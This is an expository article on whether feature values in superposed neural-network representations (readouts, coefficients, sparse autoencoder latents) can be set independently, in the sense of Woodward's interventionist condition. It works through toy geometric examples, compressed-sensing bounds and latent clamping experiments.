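# Independent settability of feature values in superposed representations

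## Features in superposition and the requirement that variables be independently settable

For a given input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. If the layer has m units, the vector has m entries and is a point in an m-dimensional activation space. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, need to describe these points in a way people can follow. They usually describe them using features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. They usually take each feature to be a direction in activation space.

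Many networks seem to represent more features than their layers have dimensions. Only m directions can be mutually perpendicular in an m-dimensional space, so the feature directions have to overlap. This way of storing features is called superposition.

Researchers also draw causal graphs in which the nodes are features and the arrows show which features affect which others. Philosophers who explain causation in terms of interventions require that each variable in such a graph can be set to any of its values, whatever values the others have. It is not obvious that features that share dimensions can meet this requirement.

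### Features as directions

Most later work starts from the picture in Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. An activation h is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

The sum runs over all d features. The vector wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the number fᵢ is its coefficient, the amount of that direction that goes into the activation. A feature may depend on the input in a complicated way. For example, whether a text is in French is not a simple function of its letters. Only the last step, from features to activation, is linear.

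To see when superposition arises, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane, since the number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

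The natural way to measure how much of a feature an activation contains is to take the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction, a number called the readout. If the directions are perpendicular and have length one, each readout equals the feature's coefficient. If they overlap, each readout also picks up some of the other features, and the change that one feature causes in another's readout is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through an example with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that any two have an inner product of −½. One unit of the first feature alone gives readouts of 1, −½ and −½. The network can remove the interference with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves 1, 0 and 0. One unit each of the first two features gives readouts of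 ½, ½ and −1, which ReLU turns into ½, ½ and 0 instead of the correct 1, 1 and 0. One unit of all three gives the zero vector, which is also the activation when no feature is present.

In a toy model the researcher can read the directions off the weights. In a trained language model nobody knows them beforehand, and a common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is the dictionary, with d directions in m dimensions and d greater than m. Each unit of the SAE is a latent. In the simplest version, the encoder computes for latent i

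aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = c + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

Here eᵢ is the encoder direction of the latent and bᵢ is an offset. The latent activation aᵢ is zero until the inner product eᵢ·h exceeds the threshold −bᵢ. The decoder multiplies each aᵢ by the latent's decoder direction wᵢ, sums the results over all latents, and adds a constant vector c. Training typically minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣᵢaᵢ, with the lengths of the wᵢ fixed. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity with weight λ, which keeps most latents at zero for any one input.

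The latents may not be the network's own features. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that score well even though they split one of the network's features into several latents. They also cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but which still came close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

"The value of a feature" can refer to at least three different numbers: the coefficient that goes into an activation, the readout taken from it, and the latent activation that an encoder computes from it. The distinction matters little when feature directions are perpendicular, but when they overlap, a researcher who reports setting a feature to 3 needs to specify which of these numbers they mean.

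### Interventions and direct causes

Interventionists hold, roughly, that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings on a storm, so barometer readings predict storms. To test whether the reading causes the storm, someone has to move the needle independently of the air pressure, such as by hand. Doing this doesn't change the weather, which shows that the reading doesn't cause the storm.

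The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an operation of this kind. In a model that gives each variable an equation in terms of its causes, do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The philosopher James Woodward, partly in work with Christopher Hitchcock, sets out the conditions an intervention must meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four requirements for an intervention on X with respect to Y. The intervention must be the only thing that determines X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when a patient given a pill recovers because of their expectations rather than the drug. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by such a route either. The intervention must also leave the other causes of Y unchanged, except for those on the path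 from X to Y.

Drawing a causal graph requires the narrower notion of a direct cause, which Woodward (2003) defines relative to a chosen set of variables V. X is a direct cause of Y with respect to V if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in V is held fixed at some value. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. For example, striking a match causes smoke only by way of a flame. If V contains the flame and the flame is held fixed, striking the match no longer changes the smoke, so the graph has no arrow from match to smoke.

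Holding the other variables fixed distinguishes X's direct influence from influence that passes through another variable in the set. But this procedure assumes that X can still be changed while all the others are fixed.

### The cholesterol case

A standard example of variables that cannot all be set independently comes from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines and concerns cholesterol and heart disease. Low-density cholesterol (LDL) promotes the build-up of plaque in the arteries, and high-density cholesterol (HDL) reduces it. In the simplified version that philosophers use, total cholesterol (TC) is the sum of the two.

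Suppose the set contains all three along with plaque, and someone wants to know whether LDL is a direct cause of plaque. The definition requires an intervention that changes LDL while holding HDL and TC fixed. But if HDL is 50 and TC is 170, LDL must be 120, so no such intervention is possible. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that LDL is not a direct cause of plaque, and the same reasoning applies to HDL and TC. Removing TC from the set solves the problem, because an intervention can then hold HDL at 50 and raise LDL from 120 to 160, which increases plaque.

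Suppose plaque is 2·LDL − HDL (the coefficients are invented). Since TC = LDL + HDL, plaque is also 3·LDL − TC, or 2·TC − 3·HDL. The coefficient on LDL should be the change in plaque per unit of LDL when the other variables stay fixed, yet it is 2 in the first formula, 3 in the second and 0 in the third. No experiment could decide between the formulas, because they disagree only about patients whose TC is not LDL + HDL, and no such patient could exist. The question "what does LDL do when HDL and TC stay fixed?" therefore has no answer, and zero would be as arbitrary as any other number.

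This shows that a null result from this set of variables provides no evidence about LDL, which is still a cause.

### Woodward's condition

Woodward's remedy is a condition on the set itself, which he calls independent fixability. In his 2020 preprint *Downward Causation and Levels*, he says that a set V meets this condition if and only if, for every variable in V and every value it can take individually, it is "possible" for an intervention to give the variable that value "concurrently with each of the other variables in V also being set" to any of their own values by separate interventions.

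How strict the condition is depends mostly on what counts as "possible". Woodward counts a combination of values as possible if it is consistent with the logical, mathematical or semantic relations among the variables and with certain structural facts about the space of states that a theory describes. In a shorter statement published the same year, he names logical and conceptual possibility along with causal possibility. Any combination that the laws of nature allow is therefore possible, and one that they rule out can still be possible if it is conceptually coherent. In mechanics, for example, Woodward counts the position and momentum of a particle as independently fixable, although the dynamics may exclude some combinations. The condition does rule out combinations that contradict themselves, such as a total that differs from the sum of its parts.

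Woodward also allows single interventions that are physically impossible. Any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly, in which case no physically possible process would be a clean intervention on the moon's pull. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward still accepts that the moon causes the tides, because Newton's theory determines what would happen if only the moon's pull were different. This difficulty hardly arises in neural networks, because an experimenter can overwrite activations with any numbers. The remaining obstacles are mostly mathematical, which is the kind that counts against independent fixability.

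The cholesterol case also shows that the condition has to cover all the variables in a set at once, as the wording of the preprint makes plain, and not just each pair. Suppose each quantity is measured as a small departure from a patient's usual level, so that it can go up or down. Then any two of LDL, HDL and TC can be set to any values if the third is allowed to follow. For example, raising LDL by 10 with TC unchanged simply means lowering HDL by 10. But the three can't all be set independently, since raising LDL by 10 with both HDL and TC unchanged is a contradiction. Woodward's shorter statement, which speaks of setting one variable while also setting any other, could be read as a test of pairs. On that reading the cholesterol set would pass, and the wrong verdict about LDL would return. In a set with thousands of variables, a check of every pair could likewise miss the constraint.

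Two variables alone can also fail to be independently settable. A wheel and one of its spokes turn together, so nobody can set the wheel at 90 degrees and leave the spoke at zero without breaking the wheel, which would change the system under study. Turning the wheel always changes the spoke's position, but it would be odd to call this a causal effect of one variable on the other. Woodward's own example, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis, is that one cannot say hello loudly without saying hello.

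Unlike the wheel, the membrane of a nerve cell has a property that can be set independently of the properties of its parts. Ion channels are parts of the membrane, and the voltage across the whole membrane affects how readily each channel conducts. In Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, the currents through the channels also affect the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a level the experimenter chooses, whatever the channels are doing. With the clamp in place, molecular interventions can change the currents and conductances of individual channels without changing the voltage. Woodward concludes that the variables are distinct enough for causation, even though one belongs to a whole and the others to its parts.

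That conclusion is a large part of why Woodward wants variables to be independently settable. Philosophers have long agreed that a cause must be distinct from its effect, and have usually taken this to mean that neither is part of the other and neither implies the other. Woodward thinks these criteria work badly for variables. It is hard to say what it would mean for a conductance to be "part" of a voltage, but one can often find out whether the two can be set independently.

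His other main reason parallels the cholesterol case. The causal exclusion argument, which Jaegwon Kim made famous, starts from the idea that any mental state is realised by some physical state of the brain. If the physical state is enough to produce a movement, the argument goes, the mental state contributes nothing further. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what should be held fixed. Treating the two states as competitors means asking what changing the mental state would do while the physical state stays the same. If the physical state determines the mental one, no such change is possible, so the lack of an additional effect is no more informative than the lack of an effect of LDL.

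Woodward calls the condition a first pass, and he admits that it relies on a prior understanding of what is possible without explaining it. Some philosophers object to it on other grounds, and some causal models build in constraints among the values. Still, the cholesterol example shows what can go wrong when someone applies the ordinary test for a direct cause to a set of variables that fails the condition.

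### Other things that "independent" can mean

Independent settability is easy to confuse with several other relations that are also called "independence". Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, discuss a number of these as separate features of the world that causal inference exploits.

Statistical independence concerns how often values occur together. Barometer readings and storms are strongly dependent in this sense, but they pass Woodward's test for independent settability because anyone can turn the needle. The voltage and conductances of a nerve cell also pass, although they rise and fall together systematically. A correlation between two features in a network's training data is therefore not by itself evidence that they can't be set separately.

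Variables can be uncorrelated and still not be independently settable. Suppose we toss two fair coins and record a third variable, whether the coins match. Any two of the three variables are statistically independent. For example, knowing that the first coin came up heads doesn't change the probability that the coins match. But only four of the eight combinations of values are possible, because the two coins determine whether they match. Joint independence of the whole set, unlike zero correlation between every pair, would guarantee that every combination is possible, provided the variables are discrete and each value has a nonzero probability.

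Independent fixability differs from the independence of a system's mechanisms. Weinberger and colleagues call a system modular, to a degree, when one can alter some of its causal relations without altering others. The related principle of independent mechanisms says that whatever determines how often each value of a cause occurs is separate from whatever determines how the effect responds to those values. For instance, if people moved to the mountains, the altitudes at which they live would change, but the way temperature falls with altitude would not. Both ideas concern the rules that connect variables, whereas independent fixability concerns the variables' values, so a system can have either property without the other. Weinberger and colleagues discuss a hypothetical network of genes in which an intervention on any one gene changes causal relations throughout the network. An experimenter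 might still be able to set every gene in it to any level, in any combination. In the cholesterol case, LDL and HDL can each act on plaque by a stable mechanism, and adding the total to the list of variables disturbs neither mechanism, but the variables on the list can then no longer all be set independently.

The philosopher David Danks has suggested to Woodward a statistical way to test whether variables can be manipulated independently. In many causal models, each variable has an equation with a noise term, which stands for all the influences that the model leaves out. Danks proposes choosing variables whose noise terms are approximately independent of one another, and perhaps also of the other causes in the equations where they occur. The idea is that such variables already vary separately in nature, much as they would if an experimenter changed each one on its own. The test would flag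 total cholesterol, which has no noise of its own once LDL and HDL are given. This seems useful in practice, but the test measures how variables happen to vary, so two variables whose noise always moves together would do badly even if an experimenter could easily set them independently.

Interpretability researchers use "independent" in their own sense. Elhage and colleagues hope that activations decompose into "independently understandable features", meaning that what a feature stands for does not depend on the values of the other features. A feature could have a constant meaning in this sense even if no one can change its value while holding the others fixed.

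Independent settability requires that each of a dictionary's d features can take any of its values, whatever values the others take, even though the activation has only m dimensions. Whether a dictionary meets this requirement may depend on whether a feature's value is defined as its coefficient, its readout or its latent activation. It may also depend on whether a combination of values counts as possible when some point in activation space has it, or only when some input makes the network produce that point.

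## How many feature values can be set at once

Suppose an experimenter can set the m entries of a layer's activation to any numbers. How many of the d feature values they can choose at once depends on whether those values are readouts, coefficients or latent activations. For now, a combination of values counts as realizable if some activation has it, even one that no input produces.

### Readouts

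The readout of feature i is rᵢ = wᵢ·h, so the m entries of h determine all d readouts. An experimenter can therefore set at most m readouts independently. Any m readouts can be set this way if their directions wᵢ are linearly independent, meaning that none of these directions is a weighted sum of the others. The other d − m readouts are then fixed weighted sums of the m chosen values.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example add up to zero. Taking the inner product of that sum with h gives

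r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 0

for every activation. If the experimenter makes the first two readouts 1 and 1, the third has to be −2. This tie is of the same kind as the one between total cholesterol and its two parts, because it follows from how the three quantities are defined. Here too a check of pairs finds nothing wrong, since any two of the readouts can have any values.

In real dictionaries, d is often many times m. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model whose activations have 2,304 entries. At most 2,304 of the 65,536 readouts, about 3.5%, can vary independently.

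Some combinations of the free readouts also require very long activation vectors. If two unit directions have an inner product of 0.99, an activation of length about 1 can give both a readout of 1. Giving one a readout of 1 and the other −1 requires an activation about 14 times as long.

Reading a feature along a direction other than its own can remove part of the problem. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector a feature adds to the activation from the "probe" vector used to read it. In their example, the vectors for two features, "cat" and "happy", lie in a plane and overlap. A probe perpendicular to the "happy" vector is unaffected by "happy" and, at the right length, returns exactly the coefficient of "cat". A second probe, perpendicular to the "cat" vector, returns the coefficient of "happy" in the same way.

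When a representation has d features in m dimensions and d is greater than m, no set of linear probes can read every feature's coefficient exactly, because the outputs of d probes applied to m numbers span at most m dimensions. Shi and colleagues calculate that if the coefficients are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance σ², the squared errors of any linear readout add up to at least (d − m)σ² on average. For the three directions at 120 degrees, reading each feature along its own direction gives an expected total squared error of 1.5σ², and the best probes reduce it to σ².

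### Coefficients

An experimenter who builds an activation as h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ can choose any d coefficients, but many different choices produce the same activation. If a list of changes c satisfies Σᵢ cᵢwᵢ = 0, adding c to the coefficients leaves h unchanged. These lists form the null space, which has at least d − m dimensions. In the 120-degree example, the three features cancel out when their coefficients are equal, so the null space contains every list with three equal entries. Adding 2 to each coefficient therefore has no effect, and coefficients of 3, 2 and 2 give the same activation as 1, 0 and 0.

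Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation exhibits superposition if its Gram matrix G, the table of inner products between all pairs of feature directions, has no inverse. When an activation is a weighted sum of the directions with coefficients f, its readouts are r = Gf. If G has no inverse, neither the readouts nor the activation determines the coefficients.

Later layers receive only h. Suppose someone changes all three coefficients from 0 to 1 and sees no change in the output. The network had the same activation both times, so the result is not evidence about what the features do. Such a coefficient is also hard to treat as a variable of the network, because a variable should have one value in any given state of the system, and the zero activation is compatible with any value of the coefficient.

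This argument assumes that coefficients can be any real numbers. Collisions are much rarer if each feature is either absent, with coefficient 0, or present at a standard strength, with coefficient 1. Two features can then share a single dimension without any collisions. For example, if one adds 1 to the activation and the other adds 2, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3. Five features can share a plane with only one collision if their directions are unit vectors arranged as a regular pentagon. The 32 combinations then give 31 distinct activations, because only all-absent and all-present give the same one.

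Finite precision limits how many feature values can be set at once. Shi and colleagues note that if each of an activation's m entries lies between −R and R, and a decoder can distinguish only values at least δ apart, it can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ activations. If Gemma's 2,304 entries have 16 bits each, an activation has at most 2^36,864 possible values, whereas 65,536 features have 2^65,536 on/off combinations. Some combinations must then share the same activation, however the features are arranged, and no decoder can tell them apart. SAE latents also vary continuously in strength, so the limit set by the null space applies in full again.

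### When a sparse list is unique

A natural way to assign one list of coefficients to each activation is to pick the list with the fewest nonzero entries. This only works if no other list ties with it. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from a small number of measurements, provides a simple sufficient condition, which David Donoho and Michael Elad published in 2003. Let all directions have length one, and let μ be the largest overlap, that is, the largest absolute inner product between two different directions. If an activation has a list with fewer than

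½(1 + 1/μ)

nonzero coefficients, then every other list for that activation has more of them.

If two different lists give the same activation, their difference c is a nonzero list in the null space, so Σᵢ cᵢwᵢ = 0. Let cⱼ be the entry of c with the largest absolute value, and take the inner product of this equation with wⱼ. The term cⱼ must cancel the contributions of the other nonzero entries, each of which is at most μ|cⱼ| in size. There must be at least 1/μ of these other entries, so c has at least 1 + 1/μ nonzero entries. But if each list has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries, their difference has fewer than 1 + 1/μ, so two such lists that give the same activation must be the same.

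In the 120-degree example μ is ½ and the bound is 1.5, which covers lists with one active feature. With two active features the guarantee is gone, and w₁ + w₂ does have a sparser description, as −w₃. The neighbours in the pentagon overlap by 0.309 and the other pairs by 0.809 in absolute value, so the bound is about 1.12 and again covers only one active feature. Number the five features in order around the pentagon. Then

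w₁ + w₃ = 0.618 w₂

and an activation built from features 1 and 3 at full strength is identical to one built from feature 2 alone at 0.618.

An activation that fails the condition may still have a unique sparsest list. If coefficients cannot be negative, −w₃ is ruled out, and w₁ + w₂ is the only sparsest description of its activation. The condition can also be much stricter than necessary, because μ depends only on the most similar pair of directions. For example, eleven directions in ten dimensions can include one pair that overlaps by 0.9 even though any ten of them are linearly independent. The condition then guarantees uniqueness only for lists with one active feature. But every list with up to five active features is unique, because two such lists differ in at most ten entries and so can't produce the same activation when any ten directions are linearly independent.

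The guarantee is weak for large dictionaries, even in the best case. Under the Welch bound, a classical result on how far apart directions can be, the largest overlap among d unit vectors in m dimensions is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). This is about 0.02 for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, so the condition covers at most 24 active features. If even one pair of latents overlaps by 0.5, the condition covers only one active feature. Miller and colleagues, who kept 20 latents active for each activation, report that directions in SAE dictionaries tend to overlap heavily unless training penalises overlap.

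Stronger guarantees come from considering groups of directions instead of the worst pair. A set of directions has a property called restricted isometry if every small group of them behaves almost like a set of perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues recount that a suitable set with this property, in on the order of k log(d/k) dimensions, makes every list with at most k nonzero entries recoverable. Among the lists that reproduce the activation, the decoder chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Random directions have the required property with high probability, but we can't assume that the directions in a trained network do.

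When sparse lists of coefficients are unique, setting one coefficient to a new value puts the network in a different state as long as few of the others are nonzero, but Woodward's condition doesn't include that restriction.

The list of coefficients is also unique only for a given dictionary, and another dictionary would give the same activation different coefficients. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a theorem about when a dictionary is the natural choice. It assumes that each activation is a sum of at most K directions with nonnegative coefficients, that the directions are well behaved in the sense of compressed sensing, and that the inputs contain a rich enough variety of feature combinations. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that describes every activation perfectly and has the best available trade-off between its size and the number of features it needs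 per input must use at least 2K features for some inputs. The assumption about combinations is especially important because the data single out one dictionary only if the features occur together in many different ways.

### Latent activations and on/off patterns

A researcher who clamps a latent, forcing it to a chosen value during a forward pass, is choosing the coefficient by which the decoder multiplies that latent's direction. The values the encoder computes from an activation are more constrained. Among the latents that are on, each aᵢ is a linear function of h plus a constant, so at most m of them can vary independently. A latent that is off only has to stay below its threshold, which excludes part of activation space without removing a dimension.

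Latent activations can therefore be set more independently than readouts. Suppose the encoder directions are the three vectors at 120 degrees and the thresholds are zero. The readouts always sum to zero, so no activation has readouts of 1, 0 and 0. But ReLU produces latent activations of 1, 0 and 0 when only the first feature is present, and it turns readouts of 1, 1 and −2 into 1, 1 and 0. An experimenter can choose any positive values for one or two of the latents while the rest stay at zero, but all three can't be positive at once.

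To see how many on/off patterns are available in general, picture a plane in which each latent switches on along a straight line. One line makes two regions. A new line that crosses n earlier ones at separate points runs through n + 1 regions and cuts each in two, so it adds n + 1. In m dimensions the boundaries are hyperplanes, flat surfaces with m − 1 dimensions, and d of them make at most

C(d,0) + C(d,1) + … + C(d,m)

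regions, where C(d,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of d. They make exactly that many if they are in general position, with no parallel boundaries or coinciding crossings. Each region has its own pattern of latents that are on and off. For three latents in a plane the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, one short of the eight conceivable patterns.

Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, also found seven possible patterns for a classifier that assigns three labels from two numbers. Without thresholds, every boundary passes through the origin and only six patterns remain. They count these with Thomas Cover's 1965 formula, 2[C(d−1,0) + … + C(d−1,m−1)]. With twice as many features as dimensions, the formula gives exactly half of all 2ᵈ patterns, and the share falls very quickly above that ratio.

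In the pentagon, only 16 of the 32 patterns of on and off features can occur. A feature counts as on when its readout exceeds a small positive threshold θ, the same for all five. The five lines where a readout equals θ are in general position, so they divide the plane into 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 regions, one for each possible pattern. These are the pattern with no feature on, the five with a single feature on, the five with two neighbours on, and the five with three in a row on. Features 1 and 3 cannot both be on while feature 2 is off. Because w₁ + w₃ = 0.618w₂, every activation satisfies r₁ + r₃ = 0.618r₂. If r₁ and r₃ both exceed θ, then r₂ exceeds 3.2θ, so feature 2 is also on.

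Raising the threshold for feature 2 above about 3.24θ makes it possible to have features 1 and 3 on with feature 2 off. But any activation that now switches feature 2 on has r₁ + r₃ greater than 2θ, so at least one of features 1 and 3 must also be on. Feature 2 can therefore no longer be on alone, and the total number of achievable patterns stays at 16.

For 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the formula allows roughly 2^14,400 of the 2^65,536 possible patterns, so almost all of them cannot occur. However, most possible patterns have about half the latents on, while SAEs keep nearly all of them off. There are only about 2^259 ways to choose 20 latents out of 65,536, far fewer than 2^14,400, so the count does not show whether every sparse pattern is available.

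### Whether every sparse pattern can be available

Grivas and colleagues prove that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to make every pattern with at most k labels on available, however many labels there are. This requires suitable directions, and very small differences in the readouts have to be good enough. One of their constructions gives each label its own point t on a circle and a direction with the entries 1, cos t, sin t, and so on up to cos kt and sin kt, apart from scaling. For any activation, the readouts around the circle then form a wave with at most k frequencies. Such a wave can cross zero 2k times, so it can be above zero at any k chosen points and below zero at all the others.

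However, the differences between readouts become very small as more labels are placed on the circle. With k = 1 and a thousand labels, the wave has to be above zero at one point and below zero at the next, 0.36 degrees away. The two readouts can differ by at most about one hundred-thousandth of the wave's height from trough to peak. When Grivas and colleagues increased the number of labels with k at 3 or more, some of the regions became too small for their solver to find at a precision of 10⁻⁸. Adding 16 random dimensions made the regions larger.

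Ordinary training does not guarantee that the useful patterns will be among those available. Grivas and colleagues trained classifiers to assign diagnostic and other codes to clinical notes, with 8,921 possible codes and at most 80 per note. A classifier with 50 dimensions in its last layer could not output the combination of seven codes that belonged to one real note, whatever numbers that layer received. They also found impossible combinations in the test data with 100 and 200 dimensions, but none with more than 200. They point out that combinations that turn up later could still be impossible for these larger classifiers.

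Choosing one item is much easier than choosing a set. Language models pick the next token by comparing scores, so a token can never be picked if some other token always scores higher. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) checked many public language and translation models for such tokens. They found them in only 13 models, all of them translation models, and concluded that most practitioners need not worry about them.

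Since tiny differences are of little use to a network with noisy or rounded activations, it makes sense to require a margin. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, do this for search engines that represent each document and each query as a vector and return the documents with the largest inner products. In terms of features, let all directions and activations have length one. For every set of k features out of d, require an activation at which the lowest readout in the set exceeds the highest readout outside it by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions must be at least

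log C(d,k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The theorem holds because activations for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore do not overlap, and only a limited number of such balls fit into a ball of radius 1 + γ. The theorem gives a necessary width but does not show that this width is sufficient.

Weller and colleagues tested how many more dimensions might be needed in practice by having an optimiser adjust the vectors directly, with no language model involved, until every pair of documents was the top pair for some query. For 100 documents, the bound with γ = 0.1 is 4 dimensions, but the optimiser needed more than 18. The circle construction needs only 5 dimensions for any number of documents, though its margins shrink as the number grows. An optimiser's failure therefore doesn't prove that a combination is impossible, because the region that allows it may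 just be too small to find.

Trained models did even worse. Weller and colleagues wrote short descriptions of what 46 people like and asked embedding models questions such as who likes apples. Each question had two right answers, and nearly every possible pair of people was the answer to some question. Directly optimised vectors could represent all the pairs in 12 dimensions. The best embedding models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, placed fewer than 60% of the right answers in the top two. Further training on similar questions hardly helped, but training on the test questions did. The models had enough dimensions but did not map the questions to the right vectors.

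All these results let the experimenter search for any activation that has the desired pattern. A network that stores features linearly is more restricted, because it adds up the directions of the active features. When at most k features are active and their coefficients lie between −1 and 1, a simple way to ensure that each readout is within ε of the right coefficient is to keep every overlap below ε/k. The errors from the active features then add up to less than ε. Garg and colleagues show that this takes a number of dimensions proportional to k² log d.

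They also prove that the layer cannot be made much narrower, even with separately chosen probes. The required width grows at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(d/k) when ε is fixed and there are many more than k³ features. In any narrower layer, some probe overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and if those k features are present together, the error exceeds ε. According to Garg and colleagues, adding a threshold and an activation function such as ReLU to the probe does not significantly increase the number of features.

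The k² comes from requiring the readouts to work for every set of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead fixes one set of k features and draws the directions at random. Without noise, all readouts are then within ε of the right values with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least (2k/ε²)·ln(2d/δ), which grows in proportion to k. If every active feature has coefficient 1, a threshold of ½ separates active from inactive features as long as every error is below ½.

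The table applies the four formulas to 65,536 features with 20 active, using a tolerance of ½ where one is needed.

| Requirement | Dimensions | Result used |
|---|---|---|
| Some activation switches on exactly the chosen set, by any margin | 41 are enough | Grivas and colleagues |
| Some activation of length one puts the chosen readouts at least 0.2 above the rest, for every set | at least 75 | Weller and colleagues |
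| The sum of the chosen directions gives the right pattern for one given set, with probability 99% over random directions | about 2,600 are enough | Vompa |
| The sum of the chosen directions gives the right pattern for every set | about 71,000 are enough | Garg and colleagues |

The last figure is larger than 65,536, which is enough dimensions to give each feature its own. The standard construction is therefore no help at this size, although a better one might exist. Gemma's 2,304 dimensions come close to Vompa's figure, which is somewhat conservative, so in a random dictionary of about that size, most sets of 20 features should be readable after simple addition. Real directions are not random, however. As Vompa notes, features that go together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and sets that contain one or both of them may behave quite differently from the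 average.

Networks also have to compute new features from the stored ones, which takes more neurons than storing features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit on layers that take in yes/no features and output whether particular pairs are both present. For a fixed number of active features, merely storing d′ such outputs takes a width proportional to log d′. An architecture that can be set up to compute any list of d′ pairs needs a width of at least about √(d′ log d′), assuming a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. This means m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. The bound applies to architectures that must handle any such list, and a network built for one particular task can be smaller. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that makes *all* pairs of d features readable with a width that grows as the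 eighth power of log d, which for a million features comes to about 25 billion neurons before constant factors. The m²/log m limit is still far above m, so a layer may compute many more features than the number of readouts an experimenter can set independently.

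## What changing one feature does to the values of the others

In most experiments on features, the experimenter changes one feature and hopes the others stay the same, rather than aiming for a particular combination of values. When feature directions overlap, whether the other values change depends on which vector the experimenter adds and on whether "value" means a coefficient, a readout or a latent activation.

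### Clamping a latent and encoding the result

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe how they clamped latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They pass an activation h through the SAE to get the reconstruction ĥ, and they keep the error h − ĥ. In the decoder's sum they replace the latent activation aᵢ with a chosen value c. They then add the error back unchanged and run the later layers on the result. Only the term for latent i differs from before, so the new activation is

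h′ = h + Δwᵢ, with Δ = c − aᵢ

Clamping therefore adds a multiple of one decoder direction, and if that direction has length one, Δ is the size of the edit. These SAEs left up to 35% of the variance of the activations unexplained, and without the error term, the edit would also have removed the unexplained part.

The other coefficients in the decoder's sum stay the same, so by that measure the edit changes one feature and nothing else. The readouts do change. Taking the inner product of h′ with the direction of another feature j gives

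rⱼ′ = rⱼ + Δ(wⱼ·wᵢ)

Changing one feature's value changes the readout of each other feature by the size of the edit times the overlap between their directions. If the directions of features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.6, raising feature 1 by 1 also raises the readout of feature 2 by 0.6.

The researcher has to run the encoder again on h′ to find the new latent activations. Before the threshold, the value of latent j changes by Δ(eⱼ·wᵢ), where eⱼ is the encoder direction of latent j and wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. A latent's encoder and decoder directions generally differ. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the encoders of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models end up close to Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of D are the decoder directions. The factor (DDᵀ)⁻¹ gives less weight to parts of activation space where many decoder directions lie close together,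 so each encoder direction partly discounts what its latent shares with others.

The shift carries over to the activation of a latent that is already on, but a latent that is off stays at zero unless the shift pushes it above its threshold. For example, a latent 0.3 below its threshold stays at zero after an upward shift of 0.2 and rises to 0.1 after a shift of 0.4.

Even the clamped latent can have a different value from the one it was set to when the encoder is run on the edited activation. Suppose the latent was off, 0.5 below its threshold, and eᵢ·wᵢ = 1. Clamping its coefficient to 3 adds 3wᵢ to the activation, but the encoder then computes a latent activation of 2.5.

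Some SAEs, including the one Miller and colleagues used, keep a fixed number of latents on for each activation, namely those with the largest values. In these SAEs, latents can affect each other even when their directions are perpendicular, because they compete for a limited number of places. If the limit is 20 and a clamp brings in a new latent, the weakest of the previous 20 drops out when the encoder runs again.

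A shift that the SAE's thresholds hide is still present in h′, which the later layers receive. Elhage and colleagues note that a network's nonlinear functions can filter out small amounts of interference. But the network's thresholds need not match the SAE's, so the later layers may respond to the shift even if the re-encoded latents look unchanged.

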